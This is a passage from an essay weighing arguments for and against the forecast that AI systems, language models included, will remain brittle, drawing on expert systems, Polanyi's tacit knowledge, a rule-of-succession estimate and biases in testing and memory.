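One reply is that although every paradigm has been brittle, each has been competent over a wider range than the last, so the remaining gaps matter less and less. Dhar supports the claim that the range has widened. In his account, each new paradigm removed work that had held back the previous one, and pre-trained models removed the need to build a separate system for each task.

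If the share of unfamiliar cases in the earlier worked example falls from 25% to 2%, system A's overall accuracy rises from 83.75% to 94.1%, although the system is as brittle as before. That accuracy would be good enough for many purposes.

But the gaps matter less only if people keep using the system for the same work. If they give it harder tasks as it improves, the share of unfamiliar cases may not fall at all. Each failure can also do more harm. In this example unfamiliar cases become 12.5 times rarer, so if each failure on one does 12.5 times as much harm, the total harm from them is unchanged. That could easily happen if people stop checking a system that is nearly always right.

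### Knowledge that nobody could write down

Another reply is that language models differ in kind from expert systems. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues by contradiction that a language model's valuable abilities are the ones that rules can't capture. If a set of rules that people could read described everything a language model does, that set would amount to an expert system. But expert systems have proved weaker than language models, so no such set can exist.

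The expert systems people built were weaker than language models, but that doesn't prove that every expert system must be. A rule set that fully described a language model would be an expert system exactly as strong as the model, and nobody has shown that such a rule set is impossible.

Cheng's more persuasive example is Cook Ding, the butcher in an old Chinese story who cuts up an ox perfectly. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he has just used. Cheng argues that separate if-then rules cannot in principle capture quantities that all depend on one another. That goes too far, because a rule can contain a formula, as MYCIN's did. But there is still a practical difficulty, because covering every combination of ten quantities, each divided into ten steps, would take ten billion separate rules.

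Cheng presents this as confirmation of the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that people know more than they can tell. Lowney (2026), in *AI and Body Knowing Revolution and Renewal in Philosophy*, similarly calls recent AI a "strong validation" of Polanyi. Cheng also cites "Polanyi's Revenge", an essay by the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, for the view that the failure of expert systems proved Polanyi right. But Kambhampati mainly criticized learned systems. He thought researchers had become so fond of unspoken knowledge that they refused to give machines rules people already knew, and he blamed this for some of the machines' lack of robustness.

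Learning from examples probably removes one cause of brittleness, the absence of knowledge that experts cannot put into words. But the learned knowledge may still fail in some situations. Chess masters also have skills they can't fully explain, and many of them missed a better checkmate because they saw a familiar one. Cheng recommends relying on external restrictions, such as controls on what a model is allowed to do, which is sensible when a system's failures are hard to foresee.

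### What weakens the forecast of lasting brittleness

There are only four cases, and language models are one of them, so at most three earlier paradigms can serve as evidence about their future. A simple rule from probability theory gives a sense of how little that is. If every possible rate of brittleness among paradigms seemed equally likely beforehand, and all *n* paradigms so far stayed brittle, then

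P(the next one stays brittle) = (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The rule gives 80% with three cases and 50% with none. It also assumes that the cases are independent, but they aren't, because statistical models and deep networks both learn from examples, often the same ones. Counting them as a single case lowers the figure to 75%. These numbers shouldn't be taken as real estimates, but they show that the count is far too weak to justify saying "will remain."

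People also remember failures better than successes, which helps the critics' case. The story of the pregnant man is still told, though it may never have happened, while few people have heard of the Nokia program that configured telephone exchanges for years. This objection is weaker against the experiments on parsers and classifiers, which counted successes as well as failures.

Replacing tests creates a similar bias. When systems pass a test, researchers write a harder one, so the best-known test at any given time is likely to be one that current systems fail. Between 2019 and 2026, the strongest models largely overcame each weakness that the ARC puzzles and games exposed, but the series could give the impression that nothing had changed. Tasks have also grown harder. Some of Lippmann's speech recognisers had to tell only ten words apart, so a language model that fails at a day's office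 work is not necessarily as brittle as they were.

### What weakens the forecast of a cure

The small number of cases does not help optimists, who have even less evidence because no earlier paradigm was completely cured of brittleness. Memory is also biased in their favour, because companies advertise their successes. Mitchell cites, for example, IBM's claim that its Watson program "understands context and nuance in seven languages".

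Passing a test also doesn't establish that a weakness has gone. Mitchell points out that researchers name tests after the ability they hope to measure, such as "General Language Understanding Evaluation", and that machines can beat people on the test without having the ability. The Winograd schemas had this problem until researchers changed the scoring. Harder tasks count against a cure as well as against lasting brittleness, because people tend to extend a system's use until it fails.

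The most serious problem for forecasts of a cure is that "brittle" has referred to several different faults. Holland wanted rules that could adapt without a programmer, Rumelhart and McClelland's group wanted networks that could tolerate incomplete inputs, and Lenat wanted programs with general knowledge to fall back on. The first two aims have largely been met, and language models have gone a long way towards the third. This progress gave no reason to expect that a network would not rely on the hospital's marker on an X-ray, or that a language model's answer would include bringing the car.

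The variety of faults also weakens the argument from history, since four paradigms with different faults are not four examples of the same problem. But it weakens predictions of a cure more, because AI will stay brittle if even one serious fault survives or a new one appears.
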